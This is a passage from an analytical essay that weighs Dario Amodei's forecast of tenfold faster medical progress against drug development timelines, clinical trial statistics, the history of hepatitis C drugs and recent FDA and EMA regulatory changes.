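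All these figures are for ideas that succeeded, and most ideas do not. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, an analysis quoted by *Science-Based Medicine*, examined 101 very promising findings that leading journals published between 1979 and 1983. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and just one of those was in extensive use. The analysis also found that if a promising technology had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years, it probably never would.

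The critics are right that medicine has usually needed decades to turn basic science into drugs. But most of that time passes before human trials, and Amodei expects AI to help most with discovery, which weakens this evidence against his forecast. If AI had cut the median 28 years before the first trial to 2.8 and left the 8 years of testing unchanged, the total would have fallen from 36 years to about 11. That is a large improvement, but it is a little over threefold rather than tenfold, and it would still just miss a ten-year deadline.

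On the median timeline, a drug approved in 2036 would be based on research that began to grow rapidly around 2000. Scientists have already published much of the biology that the next decade's medicines will use, and AI can build on that work.

It is uncertain how many of those 28 years scientists spent waiting for an idea rather than for tools, data or money. The history of the lung cancer drug sotorasib suggests that ideas matter a good deal. Smith and colleagues report that it went from first human trial to approval in about 2.8 years, one of the fastest times on record. It acts on a mutated form of KRAS, a protein that scientists linked to human cancer in 1982. For three decades most chemists thought KRAS was too smooth for a drug to bind to. In 2013 a group in California found a small pocket in one mutant form, and the first trial of sotorasib began five years later. If an AI had found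 the pocket in 1995, the drug might have arrived many years earlier. But the Californian chemists found it by testing hundreds of compounds against the protein, so an AI would have needed laboratory work as well as insight.

### Hepatitis C and the years AI could have saved

Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006, and three or four years later the cure rate for his illness had risen from 50% to roughly 95%, according to Fortune (2025). "My father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]," Amodei told the journalist Kantrowitz in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. After the Nasdaq speech, Singh asked how much of those three or four years Anthropic could help a scientist save.

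The four-year cut in development time that Narasimhan expects would have been just about enough, without a tenfold speed-up. The story is a strong argument for making medicine faster, but it supports Narasimhan's modest forecast as much as Amodei's.

Hepatitis C, a viral infection that can destroy the liver, had a similar jump in its cure rate, and its history is well documented. It is unlikely to be the disease that killed Riccardo Amodei. Kantrowitz describes that as a rare illness, whereas hepatitis C affects tens of millions of people, and its cure rate reached 95% about eight years after 2006 rather than three or four. It is still a good case for asking which years AI could have saved:

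| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Scientists identify the virus by cloning its genetic material |
| 1999 | A German group gets part of the virus to copy itself in liver cells, so that laboratories can test drugs against it |
| 2005 | Researchers grow the complete virus in cells |
| 2007 | Chemists at the company Pharmasset make sofosbuvir, which blocks the enzyme that copies the virus |
| 2011 | The FDA approves the first drugs that act directly on the virus; with the older drugs, they cure roughly two thirds to three quarters of previously untreated patients |
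| 2013 | The FDA approves sofosbuvir |
| 2014 | A single pill that combines sofosbuvir with a second drug cures about 95% |

In 2006 the standard treatment was a course of injections and tablets, which lasted about a year for patients with the most common American strain. It had severe side effects and cured about half of all patients.

Sofosbuvir reached the market 24 years after scientists identified the hepatitis C virus, but getting from new compound to approved drug took only six of those years. AI could not have shortened those six years by much, because the company was already moving about as fast as drug developers ever do. The trials were quick partly because each course of treatment lasted only weeks and a blood test soon afterwards showed whether it had worked.

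The eighteen years before 2007 offered more room for AI to save time. For the first ten, researchers had no practical way to test drugs against the virus in cells. A better thinker might have seen sooner how to make the virus copy itself, but luck also played a part. The strain that finally let laboratories grow the whole virus came from a Japanese patient with an unusually severe infection, and other strains grew poorly or not at all. From 1999 the problem was mainly chemistry. Companies had to find compounds that blocked the virus's enzymes, got into the liver and didn't poison the patient. AI that predicts how molecules behave should be most useful at this stage.

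If AI had shortened those eighteen years to six, and the final stretch had still taken six, sofosbuvir would have arrived in 2001, early enough for a patient who died of hepatitis C in 2006 to have had it. The path from virus to drug would have been twice as fast rather than ten times as fast, but the earlier drug would still have saved a great many lives. The reduction to six years is a guess, which assumes that AI could have solved most of the chemistry and part of the problem of growing the virus.

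### Why ten times the discoveries may not mean ten times the treatments

Hepatitis C is a single line of research. Across medicine, the number of new treatments approved each year could rise tenfold even if each one took as long to develop as it does now, but patients would not notice the increase until the first of the additional projects had finished testing.

A made-up example, from neither Amodei nor his critics, shows how large this effect is. Suppose AI immediately makes discovery ten times faster for ten years, and each discovery takes eight years to reach patients. Only the discoveries from the first two years then reach patients within the decade, and they are worth 20 ordinary years of progress. During the first eight years, patients receive treatments discovered before the speed-up, which adds another 8. The total is 28 ordinary years of progress instead of 100.

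| Years from discovery to patients | From discoveries before the speed-up | From discoveries after it | Total, in ordinary years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For any latency *L* of up to ten years, patients get 100 − 9*L* ordinary years of progress in the decade. Each year that AI cuts from the latency adds nine ordinary years of progress. If the latency is ten years or more, patients get ten years of progress, the same as they would have without AI.

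Eight years is a generous assumption because it roughly matches the time from first human dose to approval, leaving no time to find a compound and test it in animals. If developing a drug takes 12 years, which Narasimhan gives as the current average, none of the new discoveries would reach patients within the decade. If it takes the 8 years he hopes for, the total is 28 years of progress, as shown in the table. To reach even half of Amodei's century, the time from discovery to approval would have to fall to about five and a half years.

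The example also assumes that every discovery takes equally long, and real projects vary widely. If half of them took 5 years and half took 11, the average would still be 8, but the total would rise from 28 to 32.5 because the faster half would benefit from AI for longer. The row for 5 years assumes that latency was always 5 years. If AI instead cut it from 8 years to 5, including for projects already under way, those projects would deliver three more years' worth of progress, and the total would be 58.

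The example makes two further assumptions that favour Amodei. The first is that discovery becomes ten times faster immediately. This is unlikely, and if discovery sped up gradually, fewer discoveries would arrive in time. The second is that there are enough laboratories, trial sites and patients to test ten times as many ideas without delaying any of them.

However, the calculation counts only progress that reaches patients. The Nasdaq forecast was for "scientific and medical progress", and a discovery adds to science as soon as somebody makes it. By that measure, a full century of progress could happen within the decade even if most of the benefit to patients came later. In the 8-year case, the remaining 80 years' worth would reach patients in years 11 to 18. That would still benefit patients in the 2040s, but it would come too late for the roadshow statement's 2036 deadline.

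The time from idea to approved treatment might also grow during the decade. If laboratories and trial sites can't keep up with discovery, each new idea will join a longer queue and take more than eight years to reach patients. A long queue does let researchers test the most promising ideas first, but how much this helps depends on how well they, or their AI, can predict which ideas will work in patients.

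## Could AI make clinical trials much shorter?

Two replies to the roadshow statement depend mainly on how long clinical trials take. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, wrote in the post Marcus reproduced that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that it determines how long the whole process takes. He was excited about AI but expected progress to be "steady and incremental". Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a precision oncology company, wrote that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s.

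Kirchuk's date is right for a typical drug. At the median pace for cancer drugs in the FDA's expedited programmes, a drug that entered trials on the day of the post would be approved in early 2033. At osimertinib's pace, it would be approved in the summer of 2029. If AI cut testing from eight years to four, cures could enter trials as late as November 2032, rather than November 2028, and still meet the roadshow deadline.

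Ricks is right if you count from the start of a company's project, since trials take about eight of its roughly 12 years. The word "randomized" in that post also matters. It means that chance decides which patients get the new drug. Otherwise, doctors can't easily tell whether those patients did better because of the drug or because they were healthier to begin with. However capable an AI model is, researchers still have to treat patients and see what happens.

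### Where the time goes

Before a trial starts, the company writes a detailed plan, called the protocol, and chooses hospitals to take part. Each hospital has to agree a contract, get approval from an ethics committee, train staff and receive the drug. The hospitals then look for patients who meet the protocol's criteria. Doctors treat them and wait for the outcome the trial measures. Afterwards, statisticians analyse the data, the company writes a report, and managers decide whether to pay for the next phase.

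In *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected data on 90,366 trials of 20,760 drugs. Where a trial had no reported length, they counted from its start to the date researchers finished collecting data on the main endpoint. The figures therefore mostly leave out the final analysis and the gaps between phases.

| Length in months | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
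|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, median | 7.5 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| All trials, mean | 16.0 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Cancer, mean | 39.4 | 45.2 | 58.6 |
| Heart and circulation, mean | 9.0 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Brain and nervous system, mean | 11.2 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| Vaccines, mean | 16.9 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

The three medians add up to about four and a half years, but the sum is only a rough guide to how long one drug spends in trials, because the data include trials of drugs that were already on sale and many companies run several trials in the same phase. The cancer means add up to almost 12 years, much longer than most approved cancer drugs spent in trials. Companies often overlap the phases of cancer trials, and regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug on Phase 2 results.

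Recruitment takes up much of this time. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that it lasted a median of more than 16 months in 2025. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that the gaps between trials added about 17 months over a whole programme in 2024, and calls recruitment the largest opportunity to save time. If a drug goes through three trials that each recruit for 16 months, recruitment and gaps together take nearly five and a half years.

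For comparison, IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of the whole clinical programme at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 a year earlier according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). So more than half of the total may go on finding patients and getting from one trial to the next, though that is probably an overestimate because Phase 1 trials often recruit faster than the median. Instant recruitment wouldn't save all the time spent finding patients, since doctors treat the first patients while hospitals are still looking for the last ones.

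It is less clear whether trials are getting longer. *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI*, a brief from the consultancy Bain, reports that they have lengthened by more than a third over the past decade. Cho and colleagues found that the average trial has become shorter over two decades, although the recent drop is partly due to long trials that began in the last few years and are still running. The mix of diseases also affects how long trials take. Cancer trials recruited faster in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, but they also made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting, which cancelled out the gain.

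### Why a strong drug needs a smaller trial

In his 2024 essay, Amodei accepted that trials are slow but argued that much of the delay comes from having to test drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show whether patients benefit. Drugs that work really well get through faster. His example was the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and, in his view, arguably should have approved in about two. He thought medicine could still be radically transformed in 5 to 10 years with a delay of about a year per drug, if many drugs were tested at once and each problem took only "a few tries".

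He repeated the point in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

Statisticians can calculate how much a strong effect helps. Suppose a trial splits its patients equally between a new drug and the existing treatment and compares how long they live. Its statistical strength depends on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients. A standard formula gives the number of deaths needed:

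deaths = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate with the old treatment, so an HR of 0.7 means a 30% lower death rate. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of finding a difference by chance when there is none, and z₂ on the accepted risk of missing a real one. These risks are commonly set at 5% (counting false results in either direction) and 10%, which makes z₁ 1.96, z₂ 1.28 and the top of the fraction about 42. For an HR of 0.7, the bottom is 0.127, so the trial needs about 330 deaths.

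Estimating how many months a trial will take from the number of deaths it needs requires further assumptions. In the table below, half of the patients on the old treatment die within 12 months, and hospitals recruit 30 patients a month until enough patients have died.

| HR | Median survival with the new drug | Deaths needed | Months until the result | Patients recruited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 months | 844 | 46 | 1,370 |
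| 0.7 | 17 months | 330 | 26 | 770 |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 88 | 13 | 380 |
| 0.3 | 40 months | 29 | 8 | 230 |

Amodei is right about the main point, that more effective drugs can be tested in much shorter trials. The drug in the first row adds three months of life, like the average cancer drug he describes, and its trial takes almost four years to show that benefit. The drug in the last row more than triples survival, and its trial takes eight months. That trial also needs only a sixth as many patients, which would free hospitals to test other drugs.

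But a trial's length falls much less than the number of deaths it needs. When the hazard ratio drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the number of deaths needed falls by a factor of 11, but the length falls by a factor of only about 3.4. Few patients join in the first months, and few of those die that early, so even a small number of deaths takes a while to build up.

The eight months also cover only the final comparison. Before that, the company must find a safe dose, make enough of the drug and set up the hospitals, and afterwards it needs approval. For a very strong drug against a fatal cancer, two to three years from first human dose to approval seems realistic; osimertinib took about that long. To get that down to one year, the company would have to merge the phases and avoid almost all delays.

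The COVID-19 vaccines did have a very strong effect. In the trial of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, the main analysis counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. But the trial was also fast because about 44,000 people volunteered within months and the virus was spreading quickly, so cases built up in weeks. Governments had promised to buy the doses, and companies overlapped the trial phases. A better drug for a less common disease would have none of these other advantages. Amodei himself told Patel it took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone.

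### A drug that works is not always quick to test

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay by Ruxandra Teslo, is the most direct answer to Amodei on trials. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials more plentiful, was responding to the Patel interview. She attributes to Amodei the suggestion that trials will take one year, but in the transcript Patel supposes this. The mistake matters little because Amodei's own 2024 figure was also about a year.

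Teslo argues that Amodei confuses the chance that a drug succeeds in its trials with the time the trials take. AI could greatly raise the share of drugs that succeed, now about 10%, but researchers would still have to recruit patients for each trial, give them the drug and wait for results.

Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, is Teslo's main example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict well which drugs will work in people. About 84% of Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them, so these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

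This is strong evidence that a drug likely to succeed can still need a long trial, but weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, which is about how well drugs work rather than how often they succeed. A new osteoporosis drug has to do better than treatments that already prevent many fractures, so its added benefit is usually modest. If a drug prevented nearly all the remaining fractures, its trial would need far fewer people or much less time.

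A higher success rate can also save time by reducing the number of trials needed. If nine out of ten candidates fail, researchers may spend years testing one, learning why it failed and starting again with another. If half of them worked, patients would often get a treatment after one or two attempts, even if each attempt took as long as it does now. Amodei's "few tries" depend on this improvement.

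### Diseases that take decades to develop

The formula assumes a drug starts lowering the death rate straight away and keeps lowering it by the same proportion. That is reasonable for a drug that shrinks tumours, but not for one that prevents a disease with a long stage without symptoms. In Alzheimer's, abnormal proteins start to build up in the brain about 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear. Amodei expects AI to help prevent the disease but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

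If a drug always prevented Alzheimer's from starting but did nothing once it had started, and symptoms appeared 15 years after the disease began, a trial would need more than 15 years to show that the drug worked. Everyone who developed symptoms in the first 15 years would already have had the disease when they joined. The treated and untreated groups would develop symptoms at the same rate, so the hazard ratio would be 1 and no number of cases would be enough to show a benefit.

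Real drugs would probably also slow the disease after it has started, and researchers can enroll people who already have early brain changes. Both would shorten the wait, though probably not to a year.

Trials of treatments for people who already have Alzheimer's are much shorter. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs* covers 203 of them, with nearly 80,000 participants. Their average length rose from 21 weeks in 1992–1994 to 58 weeks in 2022–2024, and their average number of participants rose from 220 to 569. A likely reason for the longer trials is that the early drugs eased symptoms within months, while many newer ones aim to slow the decline, an effect that takes longer to see.

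The need to detect side effects also limits how much trials can be shortened. In the eight-month cancer trial above, about 115 patients would receive the new drug. If it caused a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case would be about 11%. Researchers would need to treat about 3,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. Patients who would otherwise die within a year may gladly accept that uncertainty, but healthy people who would take a preventive pill for decades have good reason not to. A short trial also can't reveal harm that takes five years to develop, however many people it enrolls.

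Trial length therefore matters more for some of the four diseases in the roadshow statement than for others. Strong drugs for advanced cancer could get through trials quickly. Patients with depression or schizophrenia often respond to treatment within weeks, so trial length is probably not the main obstacle to a cure. It is much harder to test quickly whether a treatment prevents Alzheimer's or the slow narrowing of arteries behind most heart attacks, and making either disease a relic of the past would require prevention.

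### Paperwork and recruitment

AI is already saving time on documents. Constantin reported that Anthropic's founders, in their letter to investors, wrote that the company's work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Suppose a report takes three months and a drug needs one after each of three phases. Writing all three instantly would save nine months out of a ten-year programme, or 7.5%. The real saving would be smaller because people have to check the reports and some of the writing overlaps with other work.

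In January 2026, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, made the more modest claim that drafting a trial protocol with Claude saves "weeks of time" (Buntz, 2026, *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*). Kauderer-Abrams added that companies should not let Claude write trials and deal with the FDA on its own, because the technology was not yet ready.

AI could save more time in the gaps between trials. These gaps shrank from 32 months per programme in 2022 to 17 in 2024 as the industry recovered from the pandemic, without any change in the science. An AI model could prepare the next trial for several possible results while the current one is still running. Managers would still have to decide whether to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on the next trial, and they usually want to see the current trial's results first.

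AI can search medical records for suitable trial patients and predict which hospitals will find them fastest. But privacy rules limit access to the records, and more than half of trial sites already report limited capacity, according to Bain. A longer list of candidates won't help a hospital recruit faster if it doesn't have enough research nurses.

Drug companies do report gains. Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, says AI agents are shortening its trials, The Information reported in March 2026. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) says Formation Bio has made faster trials its main business. Both companies benefit if investors believe AI works, and a trial can finish early for many other reasons, so their statements are only weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

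The gains have yet to appear in industry-wide figures. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, described a "tantalizing benefit" for AI-enabled programmes but wrote that development times had returned to their longest of the past decade. Development times are a poor test of current AI, however, because a ten-year programme that ended in 2025 began in about 2015, long before companies had language models to help with it. Recruitment times are more up to date, because most trials that filled their places in 2025 had started looking for patients in 2023 or 2024. Recruitment times have stayed close to 16 months since 2023, so AI had not made a large difference to recruitment across the industry by 2025.

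### Choosing patients and simulating the control group

AI could also change what a trial has to measure, for example by predicting which patients will respond to a drug. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in half of the patients and does nothing for the others. In a trial of everyone, the HR is roughly 0.75, and the formula gives about 510 deaths. If AI could pick out the patients who respond, a trial of only those patients would have an HR of 0.5 and need 88 deaths. Only half as many people would qualify, so recruitment would be slower, but the trial would still finish much earlier.

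Mahajan's *AI After Drug Development* gives an example of this in use. Artera AI trained a model on tissue samples from past Phase 3 prostate cancer trials, and the FDA approved it for predicting which patients will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. Mahajan works for Noetik, a start-up with a similar approach to new cancer drugs, and hopes to see their failure rate fall from 95% to 70%. Although the company depends on AI for clinical trials, Mahajan said it was "not obviously true" that the technology had borne fruit yet.

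Another possibility is to simulate the control group. Researchers use data from earlier trials to predict how the patients on the new drug would have done without it, so they don't have to give half of the patients a placebo or the old treatment. Mahajan's example is Unlearn.AI, a company that offers this for Alzheimer's trials. If the prediction were perfect, the trial would need only a quarter as many deaths as the formula gives, or 83 instead of 330 for an HR of 0.7. Every patient would also get the new drug, which would make it easier to find volunteers.

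The model's predictions will still contain some error, because care improves over time and people who join a trial are often healthier than those who don't. If the model overestimated the death rate without the drug by 25%, a useless drug would appear to have an HR of 0.8, about as good as the average cancer drug. The same error would matter much less for a drug with a true HR of 0.3, but that drug needs only a small trial anyway, so simulated controls are less useful there. A sensible compromise is to keep a smaller randomised control group and supplement it with the simulation, which saves less time but lets researchers check the predictions against real patients.

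### Earlier signs of benefit

Surrogate endpoints could save far more time than better paperwork, especially for diseases that develop slowly. If a blood test after six months reliably predicted who would get Alzheimer's 15 years later, a prevention trial could finish in about a year. Mahajan said companies are already looking for such early signs in trial data, including patterns too complex for people to recognise.

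Teslo also wants more surrogate endpoints and thinks AI can help find them. She cites a 2015 study of investment in cancer research, which found that surrogates supported about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. Teslo concludes that if trials stay slow, investment will shift towards diseases with quick endpoints, such as cancer, and away from conditions such as ageing. The comparison between blood cancers and solid tumours supports her point, although cancer is an awkward example of a disease with quick endpoints because its trials are by far the longest in the data from Cho and colleagues.

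A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, they found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. In the comments on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press, one reader worried that drug makers and regulators would settle for bad surrogates. Another commenter was willing to accept that some approved drugs would work less well than hoped if patients got more good drugs overall.

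AI can search old trials for better surrogates in days, but only if those trials measured both the early sign and the final outcome. Few such trials exist for Alzheimer's prevention. A marker that predicts the effect of one kind of drug may also fail for a drug that works differently, and this is likely to happen if AI finds completely new ways to treat a disease. Regulators could approve the first drugs based on a promising surrogate while researchers keep following the patients. That would get treatments to people sooner, at the risk of finding out years later that some don't work.

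### Could more powerful AI find faster tests?

Another reader of Teslo's essay objected that it judges Amodei's forecast by the wrong kind of AI. The reader suggested that powerful AI might invent accurate simulations of the body or grow organs from a patient's own cells for testing. If these methods gave answers 100 times faster than trials, and 99% of their results held true in people, trials might take only a couple of years. The reader added that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after treatment, nobody would insist on 15 years of further study.

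Amodei made a similar argument in 2024, writing that AI could produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that researchers have to repeat fewer human trials. The osteoporosis rats show that an animal model can predict success well, at least in one disease. Another commenter doubted that intelligence is enough, asking whether the mathematician John von Neumann would have discovered more drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader replied that von Neumann helped invent the modern computer, which has since contributed to countless medicines.

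Teslo's essay answers part of this by arguing that AI needs rich data from people to predict what will happen in people. Most of that data comes from trials, so the models can improve only as fast as trials supply it. The reader countered that a system as capable as the best researchers would by definition need no more data than they do. But about nine in ten of the best researchers' drug candidates now fail in human trials, so matching those researchers would not be enough.

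Researchers would also need proof that 99% of the system's predictions are correct, and to be 95% confident of that, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. Companies launched only 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to Roland. Past trials offer a quicker check, because researchers could test the system on thousands of results they had kept out of its training data. But most of those trials tested familiar kinds of drugs with modest effects, so a good score would be weaker evidence that the system could predict how a new kind of medicine would perform. The first treatments from such a system would still have to go through ordinary trials, and regulators would have little reason to shorten later trials until those first trials had results.

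## How much of the delay comes from regulators?

Rod Wong, a self-described "AI bull", replied to Amodei on 11 November in a post that Marcus reproduced. He asked whether someone could send Amodei "a drug dev gantt chart". A Gantt chart shows a project's tasks as bars along a calendar, so people can see which must finish before others can start. Wong listed mouse experiments, manufacturing, dealings with the FDA and clinical work as steps that developers "aren't allowed to skip".

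Dealing with the FDA is the only part of drug development that exists purely because of the regulator. A company has to manufacture its drug anyway, and a careful one would test it in animals and people even if no law required it, because doctors and insurers would want to see results. To estimate the delay regulators cause, it helps to separate the time they spend reviewing a finished application from the time companies spend gathering the evidence regulators require.

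### Reviewing a finished application

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, FDA staff take up to 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing from the application. The agency then aims to decide within ten months under standard review, or six under priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. It usually meets these targets, and in 2024 it did so for more than nine in ten of the new drugs it approved. It approved about three quarters of those drugs in the first round of review. A rejection can cause a much longer delay, since the company may have to run another trial before it can reapply.

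The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows itself 210 days to assess a drug, or 150 for an accelerated assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then has up to 67 days to issue the final decision. In recent years the whole process has usually taken about 14 months. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that outside experts consider the FDA's reviews already the fastest in the world.

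Suppose a drug takes ten years from first human dose to approval. The table shows how much sooner it would be approved if the regulator reviewed the application instantly.

| Type of review | Months from application to decision | Share of the ten years | Speed-up from instant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, priority | 8 | 7% | 1.07 times |
| FDA, standard | 12 | 10% | 1.11 times |
| EMA, typical | 14 | 12% | 1.13 times |

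Abolishing review would therefore contribute very little to a tenfold speed-up. But a year matters more when there is a fixed deadline. In the earlier example of tenfold faster discovery, cutting the wait from eight years to seven would raise the progress reaching patients within the decade from 28 ordinary years' worth to 37.

The FDA has already tried to save most of that year. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, announced vouchers for companies whose drugs served a national priority, such as affordability or a large unmet medical need, and promised these companies a decision within one to two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, these drugs must meet the same legal standards as any other.

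McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. But according to Perrone's sources, FDA staff picked some of the early drugs because they could check them quickly. One approval was for a higher dose of semaglutide, which many people already take for obesity. The results therefore don't show that the FDA could review an average new drug in two months.

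Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Perrone that a review of one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent" and that the FDA lacks the resources to do one properly. His first claim is slightly too strong, since the agency reviewed the leukaemia drug imatinib in about ten weeks in 2001. But imatinib was exceptional, and Perrone describes reviewers under pressure to cut corners. When some reviewers noticed that chemistry data seemed to be missing from Eli Lilly's application for an obesity pill, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound, according to one person involved.

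Lilly had also asked the FDA to cut the 60-day completeness check to one week, and they settled on two weeks. Saving a few weeks of review can be worth a lot of money to a company with a popular drug, even if it hardly shortens the whole programme.

It is unclear whether the vouchers will continue. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme, according to McGovern, but the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, says it is ongoing. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. One of the programme's most recent approvals was daraxonrasib, for advanced pancreatic cancer. The voucher council did not vet that drug, and the review took about as long as usual for a promising cancer medicine.

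Review could also slow down if AI produces many more drug candidates. The FDA had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If companies sent it ten times as many applications, reviewers could not meet the current targets without many more colleagues or a great deal of help from AI.

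### Gathering the evidence

Regulators have much more influence on the years before the application. A company needs the FDA's agreement before it first gives a drug to people. The agency has 30 days to object, but preparing the data takes much longer. The FDA wrote in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 2026) that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than it needed at this stage, and estimated that they could save 6 to 12 months by sending only what it requires. In those cases the delay came from companies' caution or confusion about the rules, and AI could probably help them avoid it.

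Wong's mouse experiments are also less fixed than the post suggests. In 2022 Congress ended the legal requirement to test every drug in animals, so companies can use methods such as human cells or computer models if they give the FDA enough evidence of safety. In 2026 the agency proposed further reducing animal tests for cancer drugs (*Streamlined approach could reduce time and cost*) and took comments on the draft until 30 July. Fewer animal studies could save months, but the first person to take the drug would face more risk if the replacement tests missed a toxic effect.

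Two older routes affect the human trials themselves. One is breakthrough designation, which the FDA has offered since 2012 to drugs with striking early results. Their developers get frequent advice from senior FDA staff, which helps them plan smaller or better trials. The legal standard for approval stays the same, so the main drawback is the staff time required, although the early results that earn the designation often look better than later ones.

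Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, as long as the company later confirms that patients benefit. If the surrogate is misleading, patients may take a useless drug for years.

Data on cancer drugs give a rough idea of how much time such routes save. Wong and colleagues found that the median time in human testing was 1.4 years shorter for cancer drugs in an expedited programme than for other cancer drugs. That difference probably overstates the programmes' effect, because the FDA admits the most promising drugs, which would have got through trials faster anyway.

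Since 2021, the FDA has accepted the removal of amyloid, one of the proteins that build up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, as a surrogate for clinical benefit. Aducanumab reached the market this way in 2021 and lecanemab in early 2023. Aducanumab's maker gave up on it in 2024, and lecanemab slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months in its main trial. Companies already have a faster route to approval but haven't found a drug that stops the disease, so for Alzheimer's at least, the lack of that discovery matters more than the regulator.

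### One trial instead of two

The biggest recent change concerns pivotal trials, the large studies meant to prove that a drug works. The FDA traditionally wanted two. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as data on how the drug works in the body. Vinay Prasad headed the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological medicines at the time.

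Congress has allowed the FDA to approve drugs on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997, so the new policy changes the agency's usual practice, not the law. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that over half of approvals already rested on such evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Cancer and rare-disease drugs often qualified already, and AJMC expects the new default to matter mostly for common diseases. It could therefore make more difference to heart disease and depression than to cancer.

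Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so running one instead of two would save companies a lot of money. It would save less time, because companies often run both trials at once. But the two trials compete for hospitals and patients, so if recruitment is the bottleneck, dropping one could let the other fill its places up to twice as fast.

A company that also wants to sell its drug in Europe may need a second trial anyway. The EMA has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the result is "exceptionally compelling" and statistically much stronger than usual, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The FDA set out its own policy on single trials in a draft guidance in June, *Demonstrating Substantial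 Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and took comments until 22 September. The draft is marked as non-binding and not yet for implementation, and it's too early to see an effect on development times.

### Treatments for very few patients

Some genetic diseases are too rare for an ordinary trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed in about six months for his own mutation. On 23 February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on approving such individualised therapies under a "plausible mechanism" framework (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Broadly, if doctors know exactly which fault causes a disease and can show that the treatment corrects it, improvement in a few patients may be enough evidence.

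The agency went further on 14 October, when it announced a plan for more flexible reviews of rare-disease drugs (Jensen 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Two weeks later it proposed a way to approve therapies for different groups of patients with the same disease. *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen 2026) described this as building on the agency's approach to personalised treatments. Troutman (2026) warned that the FDA may have little safety data when it approves a treatment through the plausible mechanism route.

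This route suits Amodei's forecast, since AI could help design many such therapies at once and each would need only a few patients. Curing hundreds of rare diseases would count towards a century of medical progress. It would do little to make the roadshow statement true, because most cases of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness don't come from one inherited fault that a single edit could correct.

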